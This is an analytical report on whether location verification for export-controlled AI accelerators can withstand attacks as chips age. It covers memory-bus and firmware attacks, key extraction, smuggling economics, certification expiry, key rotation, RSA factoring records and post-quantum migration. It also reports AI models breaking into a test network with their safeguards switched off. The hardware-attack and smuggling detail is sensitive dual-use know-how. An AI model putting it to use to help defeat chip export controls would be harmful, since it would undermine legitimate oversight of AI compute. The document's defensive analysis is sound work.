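Whether TEE.fail could defeat location verification depends on whose key signs the reply to the landmark server. Equipment costing under $1,000 could be enough to fake the reply if the design lets the main processor sign or vouch for it. If the accelerator signs with its own key instead, TEE.fail does not give a smuggler that key. An attacker also can't repeat the attack directly on an H100, because its memory sits in the same package as its processor and there is no removable module to put a board under.

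Another advantage the regulator has over the cloud customer is that it checks each chip by that chip's own key. Confidential computing services often accept any genuine processor, so an attacker can use one stolen key to pass off any number of fakes as genuine.

Chuang and colleagues report that services that rely on these processors have started to check that the machines are in secure data centers. Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, notes that an attestation alone gives no evidence that a machine is in one. A regulator can't use this popular remedy to protect location verification, because the remedy requires first establishing where the chip is.

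In September 2026 some of the Battering RAM researchers published an attack on DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159 for one device, which someone can install in minutes. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes it as the first attack to tamper with DDR5 memory in this way, whereas TEE.fail only read memory traffic. DDRop gets the processor to sign a false statement about what it is running, but the attestation key stays inside the processor. This alone does not help to fake a location, because the reply still comes from the real chip. It would help if the false statement could get a verifier to accept a second key held somewhere else.

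### An Nvidia card that owners unlocked

Among the protected hardware on record, Nvidia's CMP 170HX is the closest to an AI accelerator. Nvidia released the card in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency and built it on the same silicon as the A100, its best data-center GPU at the time, according to OSnews. The company restricted the card's computing power and memory to keep it from doing an A100's work.

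In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a flaw in Falcon, the security coprocessor on Nvidia's chips. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Pry's team removed the card's restrictions using only software and without obtaining Nvidia's signing keys. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk at a German hacker conference in September, described unlocking the card's full 200 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) and 64 GB of memory. A user who rented eight unlocked cards in July measured about 163 teraflops each in a common 16-bit format, according to *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, the user's post on Nvidia's developer forum. All 64 GB worked on every card, but one restriction, on 8-bit integer arithmetic, still held.

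Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* found that buyers began paying more than $1,000 for second-hand cards that had been selling for $100 to $200.

Nobody extracted an identity key, and the card is one generation older than the H100, so this is not a break of the protections that location verification would use. KOCPC attributes the card's restrictions to one-time fuses, while Krohn concluded that only the firmware imposed them. If Krohn is right, the case is weak evidence about secrets stored in fuses. It is better evidence about Nvidia's signed firmware and security coprocessor. These were supposed to stop an owner from changing what the chip does, and after about five years they no longer did.

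Those five years probably overstate how strong the protection was, because owners had little reason to want the missing features while mining was profitable. Ethereum, the main currency mined on these cards, stopped using miners in September 2022, and the cards became nearly worthless. Demand for memory to run AI models then gave people a reason to look at the cards again.

### What odds does the record support?

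Let h be the chance that somebody publicly breaks a design in any one year, if it has survived until then. If h stays the same every year, the chance that the design is still intact after five years is

(1 − h)⁵

The table also gives the odds for eight years because attackers had the chip for that long in the earlier example of a design's life.

| Annual chance of a break | Intact after 5 years | Intact after 8 years |
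|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 85% |
| 10% | 59% | 43% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% |
| 30% | 17% | 6% |

A regulator who wants a 90% chance that the protection will last five years needs a design with an annual risk of being broken of about 2%. For eight years, the annual risk needs to be about 1.3%.

The devices above did much worse. Apart from the IBM module, whose enclosure has held, the nine devices lasted a combined total of about 40 years before they broke, which corresponds to an annual risk of about 20%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 30%. Counting the IBM enclosure as 28 unbroken years would lower the estimate to about 12% and raise the chance of lasting five years from 33% to 52%. Because one product can change the result that much, 20% is only a rough estimate.

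The nine are also far from a random sample. People remember ROCA and the Switch because their protections failed, and rarely write about a secure element that worked for a decade. That makes 20% too high, perhaps by a lot.

Other biases, in contrast, can make protections seem to have lasted longer than they did. A public break shows that someone had succeeded by that date, but others may have succeeded earlier. Console hackers publish because they want credit, whereas smugglers who can copy keys and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep quiet. The ROCA flaw was exploitable from 2012 and the EUCLEAK flaw for 14 years, and there is no way to know whether anyone found either one before it was disclosed.

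The PlayStation 3, the Xbox One and the mining card all looked stronger while few people had a good reason to attack them. An accelerator under export control gives people a good reason, because it is worth tens of thousands of dollars, and more in the places where its owner is not allowed to take it. Its holder could also be a company with a laboratory and a budget, which few console hackers had.

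How well AI chips are engineered compared with the devices in the record is a matter of judgment, and Baker and colleagues are pessimistic. The experts they interviewed said that hardware companies rarely pay leading outside researchers to attack their products. When they wrote in 2025, Nvidia had no bug bounty (a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws). Its GPUs also run their security functions on a processor that does other work, while most of the experts who discussed the question would have preferred a region of the chip used only for security. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will probably not be robust, although they say the existing ones might be good enough.

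Their standard is demanding because they have in mind agreements between states, in which a chip might have to certify everything it computes. They expect the complex mechanisms to fail first, and location verification needs much less from the chip, essentially one signature that nobody else can make. They also concede that some makers have improved. Owners regularly got around the iPhone's protections in the early 2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone years without an update. However, iPhone owners usually want updates, whereas a smuggler can keep a chip on whichever firmware version suits him.

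To be 95% confident that a design's annual risk of being broken is below 2%, an analyst would need to see about 150 years of comparable protection without a break, for example 30 similar designs that each lasted five years. No such record exists for accelerators. The H100 has been on sale for about four years. Even if nobody has extracted its root key in that time, this would favor a 2% annual risk over a 20% risk by only a little more than two to one, because a design would get through four years 92% of the time at the lower risk and 41% of the time at the higher one.

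## Does breaking a chip get cheaper as it ages?

Breaking a chip usually gets cheaper as it ages. Its fuses, boot ROM and circuits stay as the factory made them, while attackers get new papers, cheaper tools, and old chips to practice on. In *Attacking smartcards*, a Radboud University lecture, Poll warns that ten-year-old cards may be easy to break today. But he also says the crucial question is whether an attack takes more effort than the attacker stands to gain. The gain from smuggling an accelerator tends to shrink as the accelerator gets older, so a cheaper attack isn't necessarily more worthwhile.

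### What changes while the chip stays the same

When AMD's EPYC Milan server processors were new, in 2021, breaking their secure processor required a physical attack. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) broke it using only software. They extracted the secret used to derive a Milan chip's attestation keys. An owner with that secret can forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version.

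The two researchers started from a boot ROM flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in a 2021 security bulletin. The bulletin gave no technical details, and for about five years nobody publicly showed that an attacker could use the flaw. That changed because the researchers worked out what the bulletin meant, not because Milan had become weaker.

The attack also became much cheaper to repeat, because running software on another thousand processors costs little. To guard against old flaws, AMD gave each firmware version its own key, and a chip running old firmware is not supposed to be able to calculate the keys of newer versions. But all of those keys come from the one secret that Shen and Qin extracted.

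Attack equipment can get cheaper very quickly. The price of equipment for a memory-bus attack, for example, fell from around $170,000 to under $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the 2025 attacks to a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory, which means the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An older Intel design for consumer PCs avoided this, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The shortcut was easier to justify when exploiting it was expensive.

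Some tools are likely to stay expensive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that the features on the most advanced chips are too fine for most common circuit-editing machines to resolve. An attacker who has to rewire an H100 needs a better machine, which is expensive even second-hand. But many attacks don't require rewiring. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks that well-funded groups without state backing could already measure a chip's power use to recover a key, or disturb its voltage to make it skip a check.

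Attackers also ruin chips while learning how to break them. At $30,000 each, 30 new accelerators cost $900,000. If the second-hand price falls to $3,000 (an invented figure), 30 used ones cost $90,000. A cheaper related chip may work just as well for practice. For example, the CMP 170HX mining card might substitute for the A100.

Keeping documents secret helps a defender only until they leak. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, and the company confirmed that the intruders had taken proprietary information and begun to publish it. The group said it had about a terabyte, including firmware and schematics. It is hard to know how much the leak helped anyone attack a chip. But Nvidia cannot make the documents secret again, and they will be just as useful in 2030 against any chip they describe that is still running.

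### AI systems that find flaws

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, although the institute had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

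Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a much easier AI Security Institute network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

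Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

For location verification, a more basic reason is that the test involved no attack on silicon. An attacker on a network can usually try again within seconds. Attacking a chip requires a person to open the package and connect the instruments, and a failed attempt may destroy the chip, so that person then has to get another one. The $168 paid for computing and would not have bought the oscilloscope. The results are no evidence that a model can get a key out of an H100's fuses.

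They are more relevant to attacks that reach a chip through its software. Shen and Qin spent much of their effort reading old bulletins and reverse-engineering firmware, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Models have become very good at this. In another test by the institute in April 2026, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert 12 hours, according to Digital Today.

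Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more directly relevant, because one of its test suites measures how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite", and finding a flaw in a well-reviewed boot ROM may be that difficult. But a manufacturer would be unwise to count on those challenges staying unsolved for the life of a chip.

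Forecasts of AI cyber capability have tended to be too low. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even that pace, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A manufacturer may finalize a chip's design two years before selling the first one, and at 4.7 months per doubling, task length would grow about 34-fold in that time. The trend could easily slow, but even if it slowed a lot, attackers would have tools that did not exist when the engineers approved the design.

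Safeguards on commercial models may stop some smugglers from using them this way. Models with openly published weights are harder to restrict, since anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. These open models trailed the best models on cybersecurity tasks by six to ten months in 2025. The AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap, though it does not claim that open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even a two-year gap would be short compared with the eight years that attackers may have a chip.

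Manufacturers can use the same models to look for flaws, and they have source code and circuit diagrams that most attackers lack. This should make future chips considerably harder to break. It helps much less with chips already sold, such as the H100, whose boot ROM Nvidia finalized before any of these models existed.

### How certification handles aging

Smart-card makers have had this problem for decades, and the European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, has rules for it. A licensed laboratory attacks the product and scores each attack using *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The score depends on five main factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to samples, and equipment. Harder attacks score higher, and a product passes at the top level only if it withstands every attack that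 scores less than 31.

The laboratory scores each factor twice, once for developing the attack and once for repeating it on another device, and adds the results. The table applies ENISA's actual points to two invented attacks on the same chip, one when it is new and one six years later.

| Factor | New chip | Points | Six years later | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month to develop, under a week to repeat | 5 + 4 | Under a month to develop, under a day to repeat | 3 + 3 |
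| Expertise | Expert for both | 5 + 4 | Expert to develop, merely proficient to repeat | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge | Closely held design documents to develop | 4 + 0 | Public, because the documents leaked | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 10 to 29 to develop, fewer than 10 to repeat | 1 + 0 | Fewer than 10 for both | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | Over €200,000 | 5 + 6 | €10,000 to €200,000 | 3 + 4 |
| Total | | 34 | | 20 |

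The new chip passes at the top level, and the old one would fail, although nobody has changed anything in it.

ENISA says the rating tables need revising from time to time because computing power grows and tools become cheaper and easier to get. It rates equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard. The equipment for a memory-bus attack has dropped from the middle price band to well inside the lowest.

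Adding the two phases suits a bank, which wants to know how hard it is to break one customer's card. A regulator worried about 10,000 chips cares more about the second phase. ENISA recognizes this problem in the extreme case where the first phase exposes a master key that every device shares, and it gives repeating the attack a score of zero.

#### Certificates that expire

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a product's security certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. The certificate holder can ask for a review when fewer than nine months remain, or earlier if it wants fresh tests against current attacks. Even if a product has not changed, the laboratory can reassess it because the threats have changed, reusing earlier results that still apply.

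*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* amended these rules in December 2025. If a product passes reassessment, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue one that covers less. New scoring tables apply to any reassessment that starts after they take effect, so a laboratory judges an old chip by current prices and attacks.

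This accounts for aging better than anything AI accelerators have now, but it would fit them imperfectly. In the earlier example, the manufacturer sells the chip from 2028 to 2030. A certificate issued at launch would expire in 2033, a year before the first chips retire and three years before the last. By then the manufacturer would have sold none for three years and might see little reason to pay for a reassessment that could embarrass it. However, the certification body can start a review itself if it has good reason, and an export regulator could make continued reassessment a condition of sale.

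The laboratory also has far less time than a smuggler. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the top level. Laboratories may extrapolate from what they find, but this can't account for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Cards and accelerators also differ in how long an attack can take and still be useful. For cards, ENISA's general figure is three to five years, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in that time. ENISA also gives the example of a card that the issuer deactivates within days of a loss report, so even a one-week attack comes too late. An owner extracting the key from his own accelerator will not report it lost, and the accelerator may run for six years or more.

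The scheme mostly reserves its top levels for smart cards and similar devices and for hardware in protective enclosures, so whole accelerators don't fit easily into them. But the Commission's list of recommended security profiles now includes one for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. A manufacturer could put the identity key in such a subsystem and have only the subsystem certified.

When a product loses its certificate, the manufacturer has to stop advertising it as certified, but the chips in data centers keep signing replies as before.

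### When does an attack pay?

Poll distinguishes the hobbyist, who wants fame, from the professional, who wants money. A simple model of the professional sets the smuggler's gain against the two costs from the first section: F to develop the attack and m (called c there) to compromise each chip. P is what the smuggler gains by moving one chip without the regulator noticing. P is less than the price of the chip, because the smuggler has to buy the chip first. With N chips,

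profit = N × (P − m) − F

so the attack pays only above

N = F ÷ (P − m)

The values in this table are invented.

| | F | m | P | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip | $5 million | $200 | $5,000 | About 1,040 |
| Older chip, still in demand | $1 million | $100 | $1,500 | About 710 |
| Older chip, little demand | $1 million | $100 | $300 | 5,000 |

In the second row, the attack costs 80% less to develop, but the gain per chip after costs has fallen by only 71%, from $4,800 to $1,400, so a smaller smuggler can now make money. In the third row, the gain per chip has fallen by 96%, so the old chip is safer than the new one was, even though it is much easier to break.

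How long the protection remains adequate therefore depends on how fast the cost of an attack falls relative to the value of the chip. If the first two rows are six years apart, F falls by about 24% a year and the gain per chip by about 19%, so the break-even number of chips drops by roughly 6% a year. That decline is slow, but the break-even number was already low enough at the start for the largest smuggled batches to exceed it. These run to about 10,000 chips, and one would bring in $48 million against development costs of $5 million.

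P does not have to fall steadily, or at all. A shortage of new chips or tighter export controls would raise it. Second-hand CMP 170HX cards sold for at least five times their old price once people knew how to unlock them.

In the model, protections that raise m age best. An attacker who breaks enough chips can recover a high F, but a high m recurs with every chip. At the first section's $40,000 per extraction, an attack that gains $5,000 per chip loses money on every one. As P falls, a smaller m is enough to make the attack unprofitable. When P is $300, an m of $400 is enough. A manufacturer worried about the last years of a chip's life should therefore give priority to making each extraction slow and laborious. The danger is that somebody finds a software route around the laboratory work, as happened with Milan.

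The risk of getting caught works the same way as m. Suppose inspectors find 5% of the diverted chips and the smuggler loses $4,000 on each one they find. That costs an average of $200 per diverted chip, which wipes out the margin in the table's third row. The same inspections would hardly reduce the $4,800 margin on a new chip.

### Where the model fails

A government may not care about making money. Petrie designs his off-switch mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If the project spent it all on unlocking 10,000 chips, that would be $100,000 per chip, several times what an accelerator costs. No smuggler would do that, but a government that can't buy the chips openly might, particularly if it expected to use what it learned on the next chip model. Petrie also considers a state working in the open, which would be an even harder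 opponent.

Ansari is less worried about laboratory attacks by states because, he argues, even a very capable state could not economically probe thousands of chips one at a time. He thinks the more serious threat is a backdoor that a state inserts during design or manufacture. In his view, hardware needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and to leave evidence that inspectors can find if a state cheats. This is sensible for laboratory attacks, but a state that pays for a class break in software can compromise every chip of that design and may leave no marks on any of them.

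The model also treats each smuggler as paying F alone. In practice, a specialist could develop the attack and sell it as a service to smugglers who each move 50 chips. Whether the attack reaches the break-even point would then depend on the total number of chips the specialist's customers divert, so looking only for large smuggling rings would miss the problem.

Publication changes the model's result most. Academics and hobbyists develop attacks for reasons unrelated to smuggling, and once they publish, anyone can use their work for free. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD in January 2026, kept it confidential until May at AMD's request, and released the source code for the whole attack. Suppose a published break lowers F from $1 million to $20,000, the cost of adapting the published code. With m at $100 and P at $1,500, the break-even number drops from about 710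 chips to 15.

ENISA assumes this kind of sharing in its scoring, with one attacker writing the instructions and another following them, but concedes that rival criminals might not share. If a smuggler keeps a break secret, F stays high for his competitors, but the regulator doesn't know about the break either. When researchers publish a break, the regulator finds out at the same time as the smugglers.

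F is also unlikely to decline as smoothly as a 24% annual rate suggests, because publishing an attack can lower it suddenly. For anyone relying on public work, a software attack on Milan cost about as much in April 2026 as in 2021, but the code was available for free by the end of May.

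## Can the keys in a deployed chip be replaced?

A published attack would do less damage if the manufacturer could give every affected chip a new key. It can replace most of the keys in a location-verification system, but not the device root key, which the factory sets in the chip's fuses and which is needed to authenticate the chip's other keys.

A key can fail over time in three unrelated ways. The longer it is in use, the more chances someone has to copy it. Researchers may find a faster way to break the signature algorithm, which would make even an uncopied key useless. The circuit that stores it may also wear out until the chip misreads the key. Replacing the key with a new one of the same type solves only the copying problem, and only if the attacker hasn't also copied the root key.

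### How long should a key last?

The usual guidance is *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US standards agency NIST. A 2025 draft revision suggests using a private signature key for one to three years, a private authentication key for one to two years, and a key from which a system derives other keys for about one year. Replacing keys regularly limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. NIST accepts longer periods for some applications, but asks users to consider the risks seriously.

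A device root key has to last for the chip's whole service life, about six years and possibly nine, which is much longer than any of these periods.

The guidance also assumes that whoever holds a key wants to protect it. NIST makes the key's owner responsible for keeping it secret and expects anyone who suspects a theft to report it, but a smuggler who copies the key from his own chip won't report doing so.

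A key's exposure to an attack like EUCLEAK, which recovered a YubiKey's private key by measuring the device while it signed, depends on how many signatures the attacker can observe, so years in use are a poor measure of it. A chip that answers 20 pings an hour for six years signs about a million replies. The H100's root key signs far less often, only to certify a new attestation key at each full reset, but the owner can reset the chip as often as he likes. A circuit that limits how often the root key can sign would slow him down more than any recommended lifetime for the key.

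One piece of NIST's advice does apply well to deployed chips. If someone receives a signed message on day 1 and keeps it safe, a theft of the key on day 15 doesn't discredit the message. The replies a regulator stored before a theft are therefore still good evidence, as long as the regulator knows roughly when the theft happened, which it won't if the owner extracted the key secretly.

### Replacing an attestation key

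Key rotation means replacing a key with a new one, whether or not anyone has stolen the old one. For an attestation key it could go like this:

1. The chip generates a new private key from random numbers and keeps it inside.
2. The chip signs a certificate for the matching public key with its device root key.
3. The manufacturer or regulator checks the certificate against the root public key it has on file for that chip.
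4. The landmark servers add the new key, and the chip answers a few pings with it.
5. The servers stop accepting the old key.

The H100 already does the first two steps at every full reset, so recovering takes little extra work if an attacker steals only an attestation key. The last step is easy to neglect. A server that accepts any key with a valid certificate chain will still accept a key stolen last year, so it needs to store one current key per chip and refuse all others.

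Rotating the attestation key fails if the attacker has the chip's root key. Suppose a smuggler copies the root key to a computer in Kuala Lumpur and moves the chip to Shenzhen. The regulator then orders a rotation. The computer generates a new attestation key, certifies it with the copied root key and sends the certificate, which passes every check. A better protocol wouldn't help, because the regulator sees only messages, and a computer that has all the chip's secrets can send any message the chip could send.

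A smuggler who copies an accelerator's identity to another machine can hide the copy by keeping the real accelerator offline. If both machines answered location checks, the conflict would be visible. A copied bank card is easier to detect because the real customer eventually notices and complains.

Some designs would limit the damage. The regulator could require both the root key and the previous attestation key to endorse each new attestation key, so an attacker who had read only the fuses would still lack the previous attestation key. The chip would then have to preserve its attestation key through a reset, which the H100 doesn't do, and someone would have to inspect any chip that lost it. Alternatively, the factory could burn in several root secrets and let the chip switch permanently from one to the next. This would help if the attacker learned the first secret by measuring the chip while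 it signed, because the chip would not yet have used the others. An attacker who can read the fuses would probably get all the secrets at once.

### Keys that the manufacturer and the regulator hold

Anyone who steals the manufacturer's firmware-signing key can approve firmware that signs whatever they want. The manufacturer can create a new signing key in an afternoon, but chips already sold will keep accepting firmware signed with the old one, because their boot ROM checks firmware using a public key, or a fingerprint of one, that the factory permanently stored in the chip.

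In 2023, extortionists published private keys that protected the start-up process of more than 100 products from the computer maker MSI, according to the security company Binarly. The machines' fuses held the matching fingerprints, which MSI could not change.

A manufacturer can prepare for the theft of a signing key by giving each chip several public keys at the factory, along with fuses that can permanently disable one of them. But a chip will still trust the stolen key if its owner never installs the update that burns the fuse, so preventing theft is more valuable than replacing keys afterward. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a chip whose security processor accepts an update only if enough designated parties have approved it. A thief would then need to steal keys from several organizations.

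The key that signs the manufacturer's certificates is easier to replace. NIST warns that a thief who has such a key can issue fraudulent certificates and fraudulent revocation lists. But Nvidia keeps a list of the public half of every H100's identity key, so it could issue new certificates for all the real chips under a new root certificate without touching any of them. A regulator with its own copy of the list could recognize the real chips without certificates, and the thief's fake chips would not be on it.

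Landmark servers can follow NIST's schedule fairly easily because their operator can reach them. If a server signs its timing results before sending them to the regulator, someone who steals its key can forge a result showing a four-millisecond reply from any chip. The operator then has to replace the key and throw out the results since it last knew the server was secure.

If chips answer only challenges signed by a landmark server, a chip with that server's public key built into its firmware would ignore its challenges once the server changes its key. Storing a single long-lived public key belonging to the regulator would be better, because the regulator could then certify each new landmark key. Letting the chip answer anyone would be simpler still, since the proof of distance doesn't depend on who asked.

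### Which algorithms do today's chips use?

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, using the standard P-384 curve. The first firmware an H100 loads seems to rely on RSA instead. The open-source part of Nvidia's driver passes the chip's security processor a public key and a signature of 3,072 bits each, the size RSA-3072 uses.

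AMD publishes less about its Instinct accelerators than about its EPYC server processors. An EPYC processor signs attestation reports with ECDSA on P-384, and AMD's certificates above that key use RSA-4096. Mixing the two algorithms gives no extra protection, because an attacker who can break RSA can forge AMD's certificates, and one who can break ECDSA can forge the processor's signature.

A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST has standardized post-quantum algorithms that should resist such a computer. The main signature standard is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST has also approved signatures that rely only on hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short fingerprint.

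### The RSA records of September 2026

RSA is secure only if nobody can factor a large number into its two secret primes. From 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored one of 862 bits. *New RSA number factored*, a post on John D. Cook's website, estimates that breaking an 862-bit key takes as much work as guessing a 74-bit secret. Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number and published the result in *RSA-896* (2026).

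Weis's record needed no new mathematics. According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), he used Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) relays Weis's view that many organizations with fleets of data-center GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, but Ivezic considers 2,048-bit keys still out of reach for ordinary computers.

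The standard estimate for the number field sieve, the best published factoring method, shows why. For a number n, the work grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring Weis's number, or around 900 GPU-years. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as Weis's number, and a 3,072-bit key about 10^17 times as much. The formula leaves out memory and some smaller terms, but no plausible correction would make RSA-3072 factorable with better GPU code.

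The records have even less bearing on ECDSA. The sieve collects numbers that split into small primes and combines them to find the factors. Points on a well-chosen elliptic curve don't split in any comparable way, so the sieve doesn't work on them. The best published attack on P-384 is a general search that takes about 2^192 steps. Making that search ten times faster would lower the exponent to about 189.

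### The December warnings

Those estimates hold for published methods, but there are also unpublished ones. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and did not name the algorithms. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

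Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, was less reserved. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes him advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The two labs and the National Security Agency (NSA) have not confirmed this.

If Prince is right about elliptic curves, somebody could calculate any H100's device root key from the matching public key, at some unknown cost. The ROCA flaw also let attackers calculate private keys from public ones without touching the chip. The hardening around the fuses wouldn't prevent this. Hiding the public keys wouldn't help much, because anyone with an ECDSA signature and the message it covers can narrow the public key down to a few candidates.

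An executive order in 2026 had already moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). From January 1, 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. On December 2 the NSA (2026) advised the operators of those systems to speed up the switch immediately, and a day later NIST (2026) urged all organizations to do the same, starting with their riskiest and most critical systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

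These dates don't bind a cloud company in Malaysia, but they matter to it indirectly because Nvidia also sells to American agencies and is unlikely to want two security designs.

One reason for the NSA's urgency doesn't apply to location verification. The agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later, but a ping reply contains nothing worth reading, and a forged one is useful only while the server is timing the reply. A regulator can therefore keep using ECDSA safely until shortly before someone can break it, though the regulator may not learn when that is.

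### Which parts of an old chip cannot change?

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. This seems at least partly true of the H100.

| Part of the system | Algorithm now | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM's check on the first firmware | Apparently RSA-3072 | No |
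| Device root key | ECDSA on P-384 | No |
| Attestation key | ECDSA on P-384 | Probably, with new firmware |
| Nvidia's certificates | ECDSA on P-384 | Yes |
| Landmark server's check | Whatever the chip uses | Yes |

Nvidia could try to keep attestation secure on old chips by issuing firmware that generates an ML-DSA attestation key. The root key would certify the new key with ECDSA, and Nvidia would record the new public key on its own servers. This has to happen before anyone can break ECDSA. Afterward, an attacker could calculate the root key and use it to certify their own ML-DSA key, as in the failed rotation above. The chip would also need to store the new key safely through resets, because the root key could no longer reliably certify a replacement.

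In the H100, the secret number already in the fuses is the elliptic-curve private key. If the ML-DSA key were derived from that number, anyone who calculated the elliptic-curve key could derive the ML-DSA key as well.

Replacing a deployed chip's signing key in time would not change its boot ROM, which would still use RSA-3072 to verify firmware. Anyone able to forge RSA-3072 signatures could load their own firmware and use it to sign with the new key or reveal it.

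New signatures could also make the distance measurement worse. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA on P-384, and a small security processor without dedicated circuits may take much longer to produce one. If signing took an extra 30 milliseconds (an invented figure), it would add 3,000 km to the radius. To avoid this, the chip and the server can first agree on a temporary secret, using the slow signature, and then time a reply that needs only a fast calculation with that secret.

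Some proposed designs would be harder still to update. Petrie's off-switch would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. As Ansari describes them, each block has its own circuit for checking ECDSA signatures on licences, with public keys in read-only memory set at the factory. If someone broke ECDSA, the blocks would accept forged licences for as long as the chip worked.

### Chips that can change algorithms

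A better design stores a random secret in the fuses instead of a signature key. The chip derives the keys it needs from this secret using a one-way function, so an attacker who calculates one of those keys can't work back to the secret.

Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for use inside larger chips, takes this approach. The first version relied mainly on ECDSA. Version 2.0 added circuits for ML-DSA, and 2.1 added ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on secret keys. A Caliptra 2.x chip derives an ECDSA identity and an ML-DSA identity from the same fuse secret, with a separate chain of certificates for each. Its boot ROM requires two signatures on firmware, one using ECDSA and the other using either ML-DSA or a hash-based scheme called LMS, so an attacker has to break both.

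The double signature looks wiser now than it did a few months ago, because ML-DSA is now in some doubt too. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind NIST's standards. At the sizes used in practice, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, at the highest security level an application can support, in systems that allow quick replacement, and preferably in combination with a scheme based on different mathematics.

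A boot ROM can never change, which is a strong argument for having it verify hash-based signatures such as LMS, whose security doesn't depend on lattices, factoring or elliptic curves. An LMS key can sign only a limited number of times, often some tens of thousands. That is plenty for firmware releases but not for a million ping replies, so ML-DSA suits the replies better.

Caliptra also addresses the possibility that someone copied the secret in the factory. A customer can burn additional random numbers into the chip after delivery, and the chip derives a second identity from these numbers and the original secret. This works well for a cloud company that distrusts its suppliers, but it helps a regulator much less, because the regulator distrusts the customer who burns in the numbers.

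*Cryptographically Assured Information Flow* (Dyer, Femrite and colleagues, 2024) presents a hardware design for devices that are hard to reach, such as satellites. The hardware's long-term guarantees don't depend on public-key cryptography. It uses one fixed secret and only symmetric methods, in which both sides of an exchange use the same key. If a signature algorithm fails, the operator can securely install another remotely.

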